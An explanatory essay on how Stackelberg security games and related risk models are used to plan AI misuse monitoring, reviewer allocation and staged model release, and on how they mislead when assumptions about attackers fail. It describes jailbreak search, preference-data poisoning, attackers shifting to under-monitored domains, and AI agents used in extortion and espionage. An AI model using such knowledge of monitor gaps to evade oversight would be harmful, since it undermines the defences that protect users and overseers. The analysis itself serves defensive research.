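# How game-theoretic security models of AI deployment mislead when their assumptions about attackers fail

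## How a security game represents a defender and an attacker

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or inspectors to protect every target, and an attacker, who studies the defence and then picks a target. The defender chooses at random which targets to protect, using probabilities set in advance, and the attacker weighs what each target would yield against the chance that it is guarded. Game theorists and computer scientists developed the model in the 2000s, and security agencies have used it to plan patrols at airports and ports. Since 2025, researchers have also proposed using it to decide which uses of an AI system to monitor, how closely to monitor them, and when to release a new model. Solving the game gives the defender a plan for dividing protection among the targets and a prediction of the damage under that plan. Both depend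 on the defender's initial description of the attacker. If that description is wrong, the plan may leave the target where an attack would do the most damage almost unprotected, and the actual damage may be several times what was predicted.

The AI case starts from misuse. A company that deploys an AI system (the provider) opens it to people it knows little about, some of whom want help with a crime. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted the operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven harm areas, including cyber operations and scams and fraud. One case was a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Providers typically monitor for misuse with an automatic filter that flags suspicious traffic. People, or a slower and more expensive model, then review the flagged conversations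 and shut down the accounts behind them. Review costs more than filtering, so the provider has to choose where its reviewers look. Anthropic adds that persistent actors keep testing its safeguards and looking for ways round them. Such actors will sooner or later notice a neglected area and move there. A game can represent that move, whereas a list of risks with fixed frequencies cannot. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a game, with reviewers as the guards and fields of application, such as coding, medicine and law, as the places to guard.

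### Targets, payoffs and coverage

In the basic model, the attacker makes one attack on one target from a fixed list. If the attacker can also choose not to attack, the modeller can add that option to the list as a dummy target, as Xu (2016) points out in *The Mysteries of Security Games*. The defender has a limited number of resources for protecting the targets, such as patrols, dog teams or hours of a reviewer's time.

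Each target has four payoffs: one each for the defender and the attacker if the target is protected when attacked, and one each if it is not. Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, give a sample target where an attack is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker if the target is protected, and −20 and 30 if it is not. The modeller may choose any payoffs, as long as protecting the attacked target makes the defender better off and the attacker worse off. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal and opposite. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, mention a target's propaganda value, which can matter a great deal to a terrorist group and hardly at all to the police.

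The model counts only what happens at the attacked target, a simplification that matters later. Once an attack happens, protection at other targets earns the defender nothing. Xu's version also assumes that protection never fails, though he notes that this assumption is easy to relax.

Coverage is the probability that a given target is protected when the attack comes. If a target has coverage c, either side's expected payoff from an attack there is

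c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered).

At coverage 0.5, an attack on the sample target gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 and the attacker an expected payoff of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10.

Suppose a provider's review team can read flagged traffic from only one of two domains at a time, computer intrusion or fraud. The provider loses 10 from an unreviewed intrusion attack and 4 from an unreviewed fraud attack. If the team is reading traffic from the domain under attack, it stops the attack and both sides get 0. The provider has in mind an attacker called "the fraudster", who can make some money from intrusion but is much better at fraud.

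| Domain attacked | Provider's loss, unreviewed | Fraudster's gain, unreviewed | Loss and gain, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraud | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, but it matters that the two sides rank the domains in opposite order. Intrusion is the provider's worst case and the fraudster's second choice.

Each day the provider assigns its team to read one kind of traffic, either fraud or intrusion. Game theorists call a definite choice like this a pure strategy. A mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. For instance, the provider could make a fresh draw each morning that selects fraud with probability 0.6 and intrusion with probability 0.4. With one team and two domains, the coverages add up to 1, so a single number describes the whole plan.

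With ten resources and a hundred targets, there are about 17 trillion possible assignments, by Jain and colleagues' count, and a mixed strategy needs a probability for each one. They avoided this by working directly with the coverages, one number per target, after showing that some mixed strategy produces any set of coverages that adds up to no more than the number of resources. That holds as long as every resource can cover any target. If a single patrol can cover only targets 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, no mixed strategy gives half coverage to 1 and to 3 while leaving 2 uncovered. The two-domain example has no such restrictions, but reviewers trained for only one kind of traffic would introduce similar ones in an AI deployment.

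### Commitment

The order of moves matters as much as the payoffs. A security game is a Stackelberg game, in which one side (the leader) commits to a strategy first and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. The idea comes from economics, where the standard case is a firm that fixes its output before a rival does. Going first can be an advantage, though it may sound like a handicap in a security problem. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a very small game to show why. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

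| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same moment, the leader plays Up, because Up pays her more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays Left and the leader gets 1. If the leader can instead bind herself to Down, and the follower can see that she has, his better reply is Right and she gets 2. Just announcing Down would not work, because the follower knows she would still gain by switching to Up afterwards.

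The leader does better still by committing to choose randomly between Up and Down. If she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he still plays Right. Her expected payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. She can get as close to 2.5 as she likes by moving the probabilities closer to even.

Conitzer distinguishes this from drawing a row at random and then committing to the row that came up. In that case the follower sees the result before he moves, so the leader can never beat her best fixed commitment, which is worth 2. The advantage comes from letting the follower know the odds but not the outcome. Xu describes the attacker in a security game similarly. He has watched long enough to know how often each place is guarded, but he has to plan the attack before the defender makes the day's draw.

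*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the usual justification for assuming that an attacker believes the defender's odds. The defender acts every day, while the attacker can watch for weeks and strike once. By acting repeatedly, the defender builds a reputation for choosing its actions in certain proportions, and the attacker learns those proportions from the defender's record. A provider's record would include which accounts it bans and how quickly.

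### The equilibrium

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other side's strategy. For the attacker in a security game, that means attacking the target with the highest expected gain at the current coverages. If several targets share the highest gain, the model needs a rule for breaking ties, because the defender may care very much which one the attacker chooses.

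Nearly all the literature adopts the strong Stackelberg equilibrium as its solution. In this equilibrium, the attacker best-responds to whatever plan the defender commits to. If several responses are equally good for him, he chooses the one that is best for the defender. The defender commits to a plan that maximizes its own payoff given these responses. Jain and colleagues trace the concept to Leitmann and the label "strong" to Breton and co-authors, who used "weak" for the opposite rule, under which the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

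In the two-domain example, let c be the coverage of fraud, so that intrusion has coverage 1 − c. An attack on fraud gets through with probability 1 − c, so its expected value to the fraudster is 6(1 − c). An attack on intrusion gets through if the team is reviewing fraud, which has probability c, so its expected value is 2c. The two are equal when 6(1 − c) = 2c, which gives c = 0.75 and an expected value of 1.5 for each. The fraudster prefers fraud when c is below 0.75 and intrusion when c is above it.

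The provider can find its best plan with a procedure that Conitzer describes for Stackelberg games in general. For each response the attacker could make, the provider finds the best plan among those that make that response optimal for the attacker. It then chooses the best of these plans.

The fraudster chooses fraud only if c is at most 0.75, and the provider then expects to lose 4(1 − c). This loss shrinks as c grows, so the provider's best plan in this case is c = 0.75, with a loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1. The fraudster chooses intrusion only if c is at least 0.75, and the provider then expects to lose 10c. This loss grows with c, so the best plan is again c = 0.75, but with a loss of 7.5. The first loss is smaller, so the first case is the equilibrium. The provider reviews fraud with probability 0.75 and intrusion with probability 0.25. The fraudster is indifferent between the two, so the tie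 rule means the attack is on fraud, and the predicted loss is 1.

| Coverage of fraud | Fraudster's expected gain from fraud | Fraudster's expected gain from intrusion | Attack goes to | Provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | fraud | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | fraud | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1.8 | 1.4 | fraud | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | fraud (tie rule) | 1 |
| 0.76 | 1.44 | 1.52 | intrusion | 7.6 |
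| 1 | 0 | 2 | intrusion | 10 |

Randomizing reduces the provider's loss considerably. Its best fixed schedule is to review intrusion every day and accept fraud, which gives a loss of 4. An even split reduces the loss to 2, and the equilibrium plan reduces it to 1.

The table also shows that a small change in review can sharply increase the expected loss, even when it adds review where the attack is expected. Shifting one percentage point of review from intrusion to fraud, the expected target, makes fraud worth 1.44 to the attacker and intrusion 1.52. The attacker therefore switches to intrusion, where the provider loses 10 if an attack succeeds and the team is not reviewing 76 per cent of the time. The expected loss rises from 1 to 7.6.

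Jain and colleagues' ORIGAMI algorithm reaches the same plan in a different way. It starts with the target the attacker would most like to hit unprotected and adds coverage there until the next most attractive target is equally good. It then raises coverage on both, keeping them equally attractive, and brings in further targets the same way until the resources run out. In the example, it first covers fraud until the gain there drops from 6 to 2, the value of an uncovered intrusion attack, which takes two thirds of the team's time. The remaining third is split so that both gains fall at the same rate. Each unit of coverage takes 6 off the fraudster's gain from fraud but only 2 off the gain from intrusion, so intrusion needs three times as much of the remaining time as fraud. Intrusion gets a quarter of the team's total time and fraud gets another twelfth, which brings coverage to 0.75 for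 fraud and 0.25 for intrusion.

That calculation does not use the provider's losses. If an unreviewed intrusion caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the plan would still be 0.75 and 0.25, and the predicted loss would still be 1. This is correct inside the model, where the fraudster never attempts an intrusion and so that loss never occurs. But the provider's division of effort then depends entirely on the attacker's two gains, which are the numbers the provider is least able to observe.

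### The tie

It is odd to assume that an attacker settles ties in the defender's favour, but the assumption has a standard defence. Sinha, Fang and colleagues argue in *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey of the field, that the defender can usually change the equilibrium plan slightly and so give the attacker a strict reason to do what the tie rule had him do anyway. For example, the provider could review fraud with probability 0.74. Fraud would then be worth 1.56 to the fraudster and intrusion 1.48, and the expected loss would be 1.04. On this view the rule is a technical convenience. If the fraudster instead settles ties against the provider, 0.75 is a terrible plan but 0.74 is a good one, and plans keep improving as the probability approaches 0.75 from below, so no plan is the best. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium therefore does not exist here, whereas a strong one exists in every Stackelberg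 game.

The defence is sound for the predicted loss but less reassuring about the plan itself. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem is general. In finite Stackelberg games with both players' payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, unique and one of two kinds. Either it is a pure strategy and the follower has no other best response that would hurt the leader, or it is a mixed strategy and the follower does have one. They call the second kind unstable.

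The provider's plan is a lottery, and it is unstable in this sense because the fraudster gains just as much by attacking intrusion, but the provider then loses 7.5 instead of 1. The theorem applies directly to this example because a game with two targets and one resource has as many free payoffs as any other two-by-two game. In larger security games, the payoffs are less free because they depend only on the attacked target, so the theorem does not automatically carry over. Ties still arise in those games because ORIGAMI is designed to equalize the attacker's gains. Sinha and colleagues' illustration has four targets and two resources, with coverages of one half, one third, one half and two thirds. Calculating from their payoffs gives the attacker an expected payoff of exactly 0 at every target, while the defender's ranges from −0.5 at the first target, which the tie rule picks, to about −4.7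 at the fourth.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the difference is negligible. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the chance that the best commitment is a lottery and that a bad tie lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most of the order of Δ/W. Lotteries with a trivial difference are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely, but large differences are not necessarily the norm, because the best commitment may well be pure.

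Moving slightly off the tie gives the provider only limited protection. At 0.74 the fraudster prefers fraud by 0.08, and if the fraudster ignores or misjudges so small an advantage, the provider loses 7.4. At 0.70 the preference grows to 0.4, but the predicted loss rises to 1.2. The provider can gain a margin of safety by accepting a higher predicted loss, but the equilibrium does not determine how large that margin should be. The problem arises in the example because the fraudster and the provider value the two domains differently. It would not arise in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

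### What the figure of 1 assumes

A defender who is unsure which attacker it faces can use a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender lists several attacker types, each with its own payoffs, and gives each type a probability. It then commits to the plan with the best average result when every type chooses its best response to that plan. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) solved this kind of game for airport scheduling in *Playing Games for Security*.

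The provider in the example has a single type, and its predicted loss of 1 depends on five assumptions about the fraudster. One is that the fraudster sees the odds in the provider's plan, 0.75 and 0.25, but not the result of the morning's draw. Another is that the provider knows the fraudster's payoffs of 6 and 2, which determined those odds. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the defender needs the attacker's payoffs to compute its plan, while the attacker can respond without knowing the defender's.

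The list of attacks also has to be complete. The fraudster makes one attack, on intrusion or on fraud, with no third domain and no way to combine the two. The fraudster must always choose the best option, even when the options differ by only a few hundredths, and must settle exact ties in the provider's favour. Finally, the fraudster has to be the only kind of attacker. The plan leaves intrusion unreviewed three days out of four, and the prediction stays at 1 only because no attacker in the model would rather break into computers than commit fraud.

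## The models proposed for AI misuse, monitoring and release

The two-domain example supplied the numbers, but a provider that wants to use a security game has to find its own. It must first decide what counts as an attack and who might carry one out. Researchers who model AI misuse have made these choices in very different ways. Some solve a game in which the attacker responds to the provider's plan. Others estimate how much harm a certain kind of attacker will do, without modeling how that attacker responds to the plan.

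### Games about where to look and how to reply

Kim and colleagues propose three games, and the one about reviewers is closest to the two-domain example. It divides reviewers, both human experts and weaker language models, among fields of application. Coding errors may be frequent but minor, while medical errors may be rarer and far more harmful, so the value of an hour of review depends on the field. The game determines only which field each reviewer works on. Within that field, reviewers use the usual methods, such as trying to persuade the model to give unsafe answers.

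Their second game concerns training data. Developers often tune a model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and a malicious annotator can submit false ones. Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of such data meaningfully shifted a model's outputs. In their game, the attacker corrupts whichever data will push the model furthest from the developer's stated principles, and the defender commits in advance to a policy for rechecking annotators' work. They assume that the attacker sees this policy, which they regard as conservative. An annotator may learn from experience whose work gets rechecked.

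In the third game, a provider assigns several models to tasks but does not have the resources to use the most capable one for every task. The targets are the tasks, such as writing code or processing sensitive data, and giving a task to a more reliable model is the equivalent of posting a guard. An attack can be a malicious prompt aimed at a task that a weak model handles, or an ordinary failure of the model with no attacker involved.

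That last option matters more than it may seem to. In both the reviewer game and the task game, the adversary can be a person or can stand for uncertainty about where a model will go wrong, and these call for different plans. Suppose that the provider in the two-domain example faces no fraudster, only a steady stream of incidents, of which 80 per cent are fraud and 20 per cent are intrusion whatever the team reads. If c is again the coverage of fraud, the expected loss per incident is

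0.8 × 4 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × 10 × c = 3.2 − 1.2c.

The best plan is to read fraud traffic every day, which gives a loss of 2, with no reason to randomize. Against the fraudster, the same plan would lose 10. Kim and colleagues cover both cases with one game by treating nature as an adversary that causes failures where protection is weakest. This is pessimistic for errors, which have no particular tendency to occur there.

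The paper is a proposal with no solved game and no data, although it cites the use of security games by airport police and the US Coast Guard as a track record. It also acknowledges obstacles to applying the games. To fill in the payoffs for the data-auditing game, a developer would need to know how much each corrupted sample changes the model's behaviour, and would have to estimate this from noisy data while annotators may be colluding and the dataset keeps changing. For the reviewer game, the payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average error rates. For the task game, the provider does not know in advance how each model fails on each task and would have to learn this during deployment.

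The targets are also hard to list. An airport has a fixed number of terminals, but people can ask a language model to do almost anything. Many tasks have several parts, and some failures appear late or only when several models interact. Kim and colleagues do not know how to represent such composite weaknesses as targets. They also expect it to be hard to learn what attackers are like, because the available evidence is small collections of jailbreak logs and records from red teams, which developers pay to attack their own systems. A provider's whole plan depends on the attacker's gains, which it would have to infer from this evidence.

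Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a single conversation as a game between a defender and an attacker. The attacker is a user who wants a jailbreak, meaning a reply that the model's safeguards should have prevented. In each round the defender accepts the request, refuses it or redirects the conversation, and the attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. These payoffs are set by definition, and the game is meant to help the defender decide which prompts to block.

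Unlike the fraudster, who knows only the odds of review, this attacker sees the defender's actual move before responding, so the defender gains nothing by randomizing. The defender must instead plan ahead, because a redirection that is harmless on its own may give the attacker an opening for the next prompt.

The payoffs don't penalize the attacker for a blocked prompt. With a real provider, the attacker would lose time and might have an account banned, but in this game the attacker has no reason to stop before the last round. The payoffs also leave out the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The defender loses nothing by refusing, so a model that refuses every request plays optimally. Han and Zhu avoid that outcome in practice by blocking only prompts that closely resemble ones known to succeed, either in the conversation itself or in a simulation.

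They also cannot solve the full game, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. They settle for a local condition in which the attacker's average chance of success is low among prompts similar to the current one. This is weaker than a standard equilibrium, because a best-responding attacker looks for the one prompt that works, and such a prompt can exist even when the average is low. They tested the defence on four language models, using a search program in place of human attackers. On DeepSeek-V3, with 200 prompts per run and the stronger of two search methods, the defence cut the average number of jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4.

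### A game about when to release

Before a provider has any traffic to review, it has to decide who gets a new model and when. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this decision for models that are good at finding flaws in software. The game has three players. The AI developer moves first and chooses how many weeks only defenders, such as software companies, can use the new model. It can also release the model to everyone immediately or withhold it from everyone.

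The defender and the adversary then race over a small number of software flaws. The adversary has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Shipping a patch also helps the adversary, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. An adversary with a working exploit can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched.

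The adversary in this zero-sum game wants to do as much damage as possible and loses nothing by attacking. Both sides see each other's progress in full. Landolt and colleagues based the speed at which users install patches on industry data, in which fixing a flaw took about 63 days on average. Nobody can observe the weekly chances of success directly, so they had a panel of five simulated experts estimate them. Each expert was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a different professional persona, and each read benchmark results and developers' reports first. The panel put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 0.14 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at 0.26 with its successor in the study, Claude Mythos Preview.

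These estimates are enough to show why a head start helps. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the panel's figures are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it, and shipping takes one week. For a single flaw, this gives:

| | Average time |
|---|---|
| Defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch | 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks |
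| Adversary with Mythos Preview has an exploit | 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks |
| Adversary with Opus 4.6 has an exploit | 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks |

The paper's main finding is that the defender's result depends on the gap between its model and the adversary's, and hardly at all on the level they share. If both sides have the new model, the adversary usually finishes first, but the defender usually does if the adversary still has the old one. When Landolt and colleagues upgraded both sides together from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the defender's result barely changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22, where 1 is a week's damage from a fully exposed flaw. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

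For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws at stake, the best plan gives defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's result by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. To reflect disagreement within the panel, the capability figures were also drawn at random, 150 times for each new generation of model, and some period of exclusive access was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws.

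The length of the period is much less certain than the case for having one. With one flaw instead of two, the median for the same pair of models was 12 weeks. The length also depends on what each week of delay costs the developer, for which there is no public data. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05, chosen from the range in which an intermediate period is optimal. They found that exclusive access remained the best choice across the costs they examined, but they present the number of weeks as conditional on the cost.

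The paper treats the harm its modeled adversary causes as an upper bound, since real attackers have expenses and would attack less. The bound holds only if everything else in the model is right. The paper acknowledges that full visibility makes its defender stronger than any real one, because a real defender cannot watch the adversary's progress and time patches accordingly. Assuming full visibility lowers the estimated harm, while ignoring attackers' expenses raises it, so the net effect on the estimate is unclear.

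The recommendation also depends on the adversary staying on the old model for exactly as long as the developer chooses. If an early user leaks access, or a rival company releases an equally capable model, the adversary's 11.7 weeks shrink to 7.1 and the defender loses the race again. The paper leaves competition between laboratories to future work, but compares its result with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, but it does not show what attackers did in the meantime.

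### From hours of effort to expected harm

In the models described so far, attackers always choose their best move. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates misuse risk without a strategic attacker. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one is meant to help a developer decide whether to deploy an AI assistant and when to tighten its safeguards or restrict access. Its central component is an "uplift model", which converts the time that a malicious user loses to safeguards into an estimate of additional harm.

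The attacker is a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who wants to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year (a), how much damage a successful one does (D), and how the time people are willing to spend is distributed (f). For any situation, expected harm per year is then

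a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The integral is the average chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

The calculation compares three versions of p. The first is for a world without the assistant. (The published formula for this step contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, which contradicts the paper's own definitions and is evidently a slip.) The second is for an assistant with no safeguards, which experts estimate from tests of what the model can do. The third, for the assistant as deployed, comes from shifting the second. Suppose that a novice using the unprotected assistant makes Q useful requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed. If getting those r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, the novice reaches the same point after r/Q + E(r) days, with the same chance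 of success as before:

p_deployed(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The developer subtracts expected harm without the assistant from expected harm with the deployed one. The difference is the uplift.

In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year and each success does 100 units of damage. An attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success if the novice completes the necessary work and no chance otherwise, which keeps the integral simple. With the unprotected assistant, the work takes 100 requests at 5 a day, or 20 days. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days.

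| Situation | Days of work needed | Share of novices who last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 1% | 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 50% | 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 100 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 5% | 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

The uplift is 10 − 2 = 8. The safeguards have removed most of the added risk without permanently blocking any particular request. A security game in which protection either works or fails cannot easily represent this partial reduction.

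The extra time E(r) has the firmest basis of all the inputs. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each member takes. The team has at least the resources of a novice, including any jailbreaks that circulate online or on black markets, and earns more when it succeeds. Bans would interrupt the search, so the developer leaves the team's accounts open during the main test and adds time to the members' scores, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account. If red-team members are more skilled than novices, their times will understate the obstacles that novices face, so the estimate will err on the safe side.

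Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false", although a developer can choose pessimistic values for all of them. The two that matter most here are that attempts are independent of each other and that their number is fixed. Yet one person may find a jailbreak that works for every request and publish it, and E(r) then falls to almost nothing for everybody at once. In the invented example, harm would climb from 10 towards 100. In a separate simulation of this case, with illustrative settings, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appears. That would leave enough time for a developer able to respond within one month. It would not leave enough time if the harm took only days to carry out, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

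Because the number of attempts is fixed, the model also leaves out attackers who respond to safeguards by trying something else. Novices make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly, along the one route that the safety case examines. If the provider in the two-domain example raises its coverage of fraud from 0.75 to 0.76, an estimate confined to fraud shows the expected loss falling from 1 to 0.96. That estimate misses the fraudster's move to intrusion, which raises the loss to 7.6. The omission may be minor when the attacker is a novice with a fixed plan, but serious when the attacker is a professional criminal. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend caution wherever a safety case depends on its details.

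### From attacker profiles to annual losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of attackers. It presents nine models of cyber attacks, each with its own attacker, target and method. The attackers are classified on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). In these models, an OC1 attacker sends phishing messages, OC3 groups run ransomware attacks on small or large companies, OC4 groups sabotage infrastructure, and an OC5 attacker carries out espionage.

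For each scenario, the expected loss per year comes from four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage an attacker has to get through, such as gaining initial access or moving through the victim's network. Each probability assumes success at the stage before. The model represents all this as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones depend on which. Drawing random values for every quantity many times gives a range of possible losses.

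The estimates start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help, which the authors built from incident records, published statistics and experts' corrections. To add the effect of AI, they asked experts what value a given factor would take if a certain benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. The tasks came from two sets of security exercises, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 human experts approached answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the larger set of models the authors used five simulated experts run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

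In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, which the simulated experts attributed to personalized messages and faster research on victims. AI showed no general tendency to help weak attackers more than strong ones or the reverse, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across scenarios.

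Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases may be partly real, since the simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled operators or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baseline estimates had long tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

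The human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by as much as 70 per cent. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent lower, the product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the original, or about one thirty-seventh. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, their estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope the method will eventually help defenders set priorities, developers decide on deployment and regulators define acceptable levels of risk.

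These attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system because they have either bypassed its safeguards or run their own modified model. The calculation therefore does not include review, so a provider cannot use the results directly to compare two review plans. The attackers also do not observe the defence or choose among targets. Murray and colleagues compared paired scenarios with small and large targets to see whether AI leads attackers to take on bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less. Experts supplied these numbers for each scenario, so any shift between targets reflects their judgement and not a choice the attacker makes in the model.

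A companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), makes the related admission that its calculations do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although one would expect more people to try an attack that has become more likely to work. Experts may take this into account when they estimate the number of attackers, but the calculation does not require them to.

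Real attacks have also blurred the attacker profiles. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a separate proposal to use Bayesian networks, begins with cases that Anthropic reported. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month. Later that year a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The first case is hard to place on a scale from amateurs to states, because the criminal was near the amateur end but the operation was not. It also fits poorly with the uplift model, which defines its attacker by inexperience and a small budget.

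### The assumptions side by side

| Model | Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker wants | Response to the defence | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Malicious annotator or user, or nature | The defender's policy, at least in part | To do harm where protection is weak | Moves to the weakest point | None yet |
| Han and Zhu | User seeking a jailbreak | Every reply | A jailbreak, at no cost per attempt | Writes a new prompt | Payoffs set by definition |
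| Landolt and colleagues | Attacker exploiting software flaws | All of the defender's progress | Maximum damage | Changes flaw or method | Simulated experts, patching data, assumed costs |
| Clymer and colleagues | Novice with a small budget | Whatever a novice could find out | Large-scale harm by one route | Same requests, more slowly | Experts, capability tests, red team |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine profiles, from amateurs to states | Not modelled | Money, disruption or secrets, depending on the scenario | None | Incident data, human and simulated experts |

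None of these researchers checked their model's predictions against the behaviour of real attackers. Murray and colleagues came closest, because they drew their baseline partly from records of real attacks, but they relied on expert judgement to estimate what AI adds. The uplift model uses a red team, in which real people try to defeat real safeguards. A red team can measure how long that takes, but not how many criminals will try or when they will give up.

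In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested an expert reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which suggests he was attentive and knowledgeable but doesn't show that the other nine figures were right. Murray and colleagues write that there is still too little data on AI-linked harm to validate such models properly. They add that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures showed no change, its estimates would need review.

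## What the attacker knows about the defence

The predicted loss of 1 in the two-domain example is based on the assumption that the fraudster knows the odds of review, 0.75 for fraud and 0.25 for intrusion, but not the day's assignment. A real attacker may not know the odds, or may have them wrong, because he has watched the provider too briefly or not at all. He may also find out the day's assignment before he acts.

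Kim and colleagues accept that full visibility is unrealistic but defend assuming it as a "conservative design principle", arguing that a policy that withstands a partial leak will probably also do well in milder conditions. If they are right, a provider can plan for a well-informed attacker and expect to do at least as well against an ignorant one. The two-domain example is a simple way to check this.

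### An attacker who has not watched

If the fraudster cannot observe the odds, the provider gains nothing by committing to them, and both sides in effect choose at the same moment. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In many games, the plan a leader should commit to, called the Stackelberg plan, is not part of any Nash equilibrium, so a defender who does not know whether anyone is watching has to guess which kind of plan to use. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in security games, every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash equilibrium plan if the defender's schedules meet a certain condition, so the defender can then use the Stackelberg plan in either case.

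The proof shows that a Stackelberg plan makes the attacker's best available gain as small as possible. If the provider reviews fraud two thirds of the time, the fraudster can gain 2 from fraud, although a coverage of 0.75 would hold him to 1.5. At a coverage of 0.74, the fraudster would still prefer fraud but would succeed less often, so two thirds is not the provider's best commitment. The same argument rules out any other plan that leaves the attacker more than the minimum.

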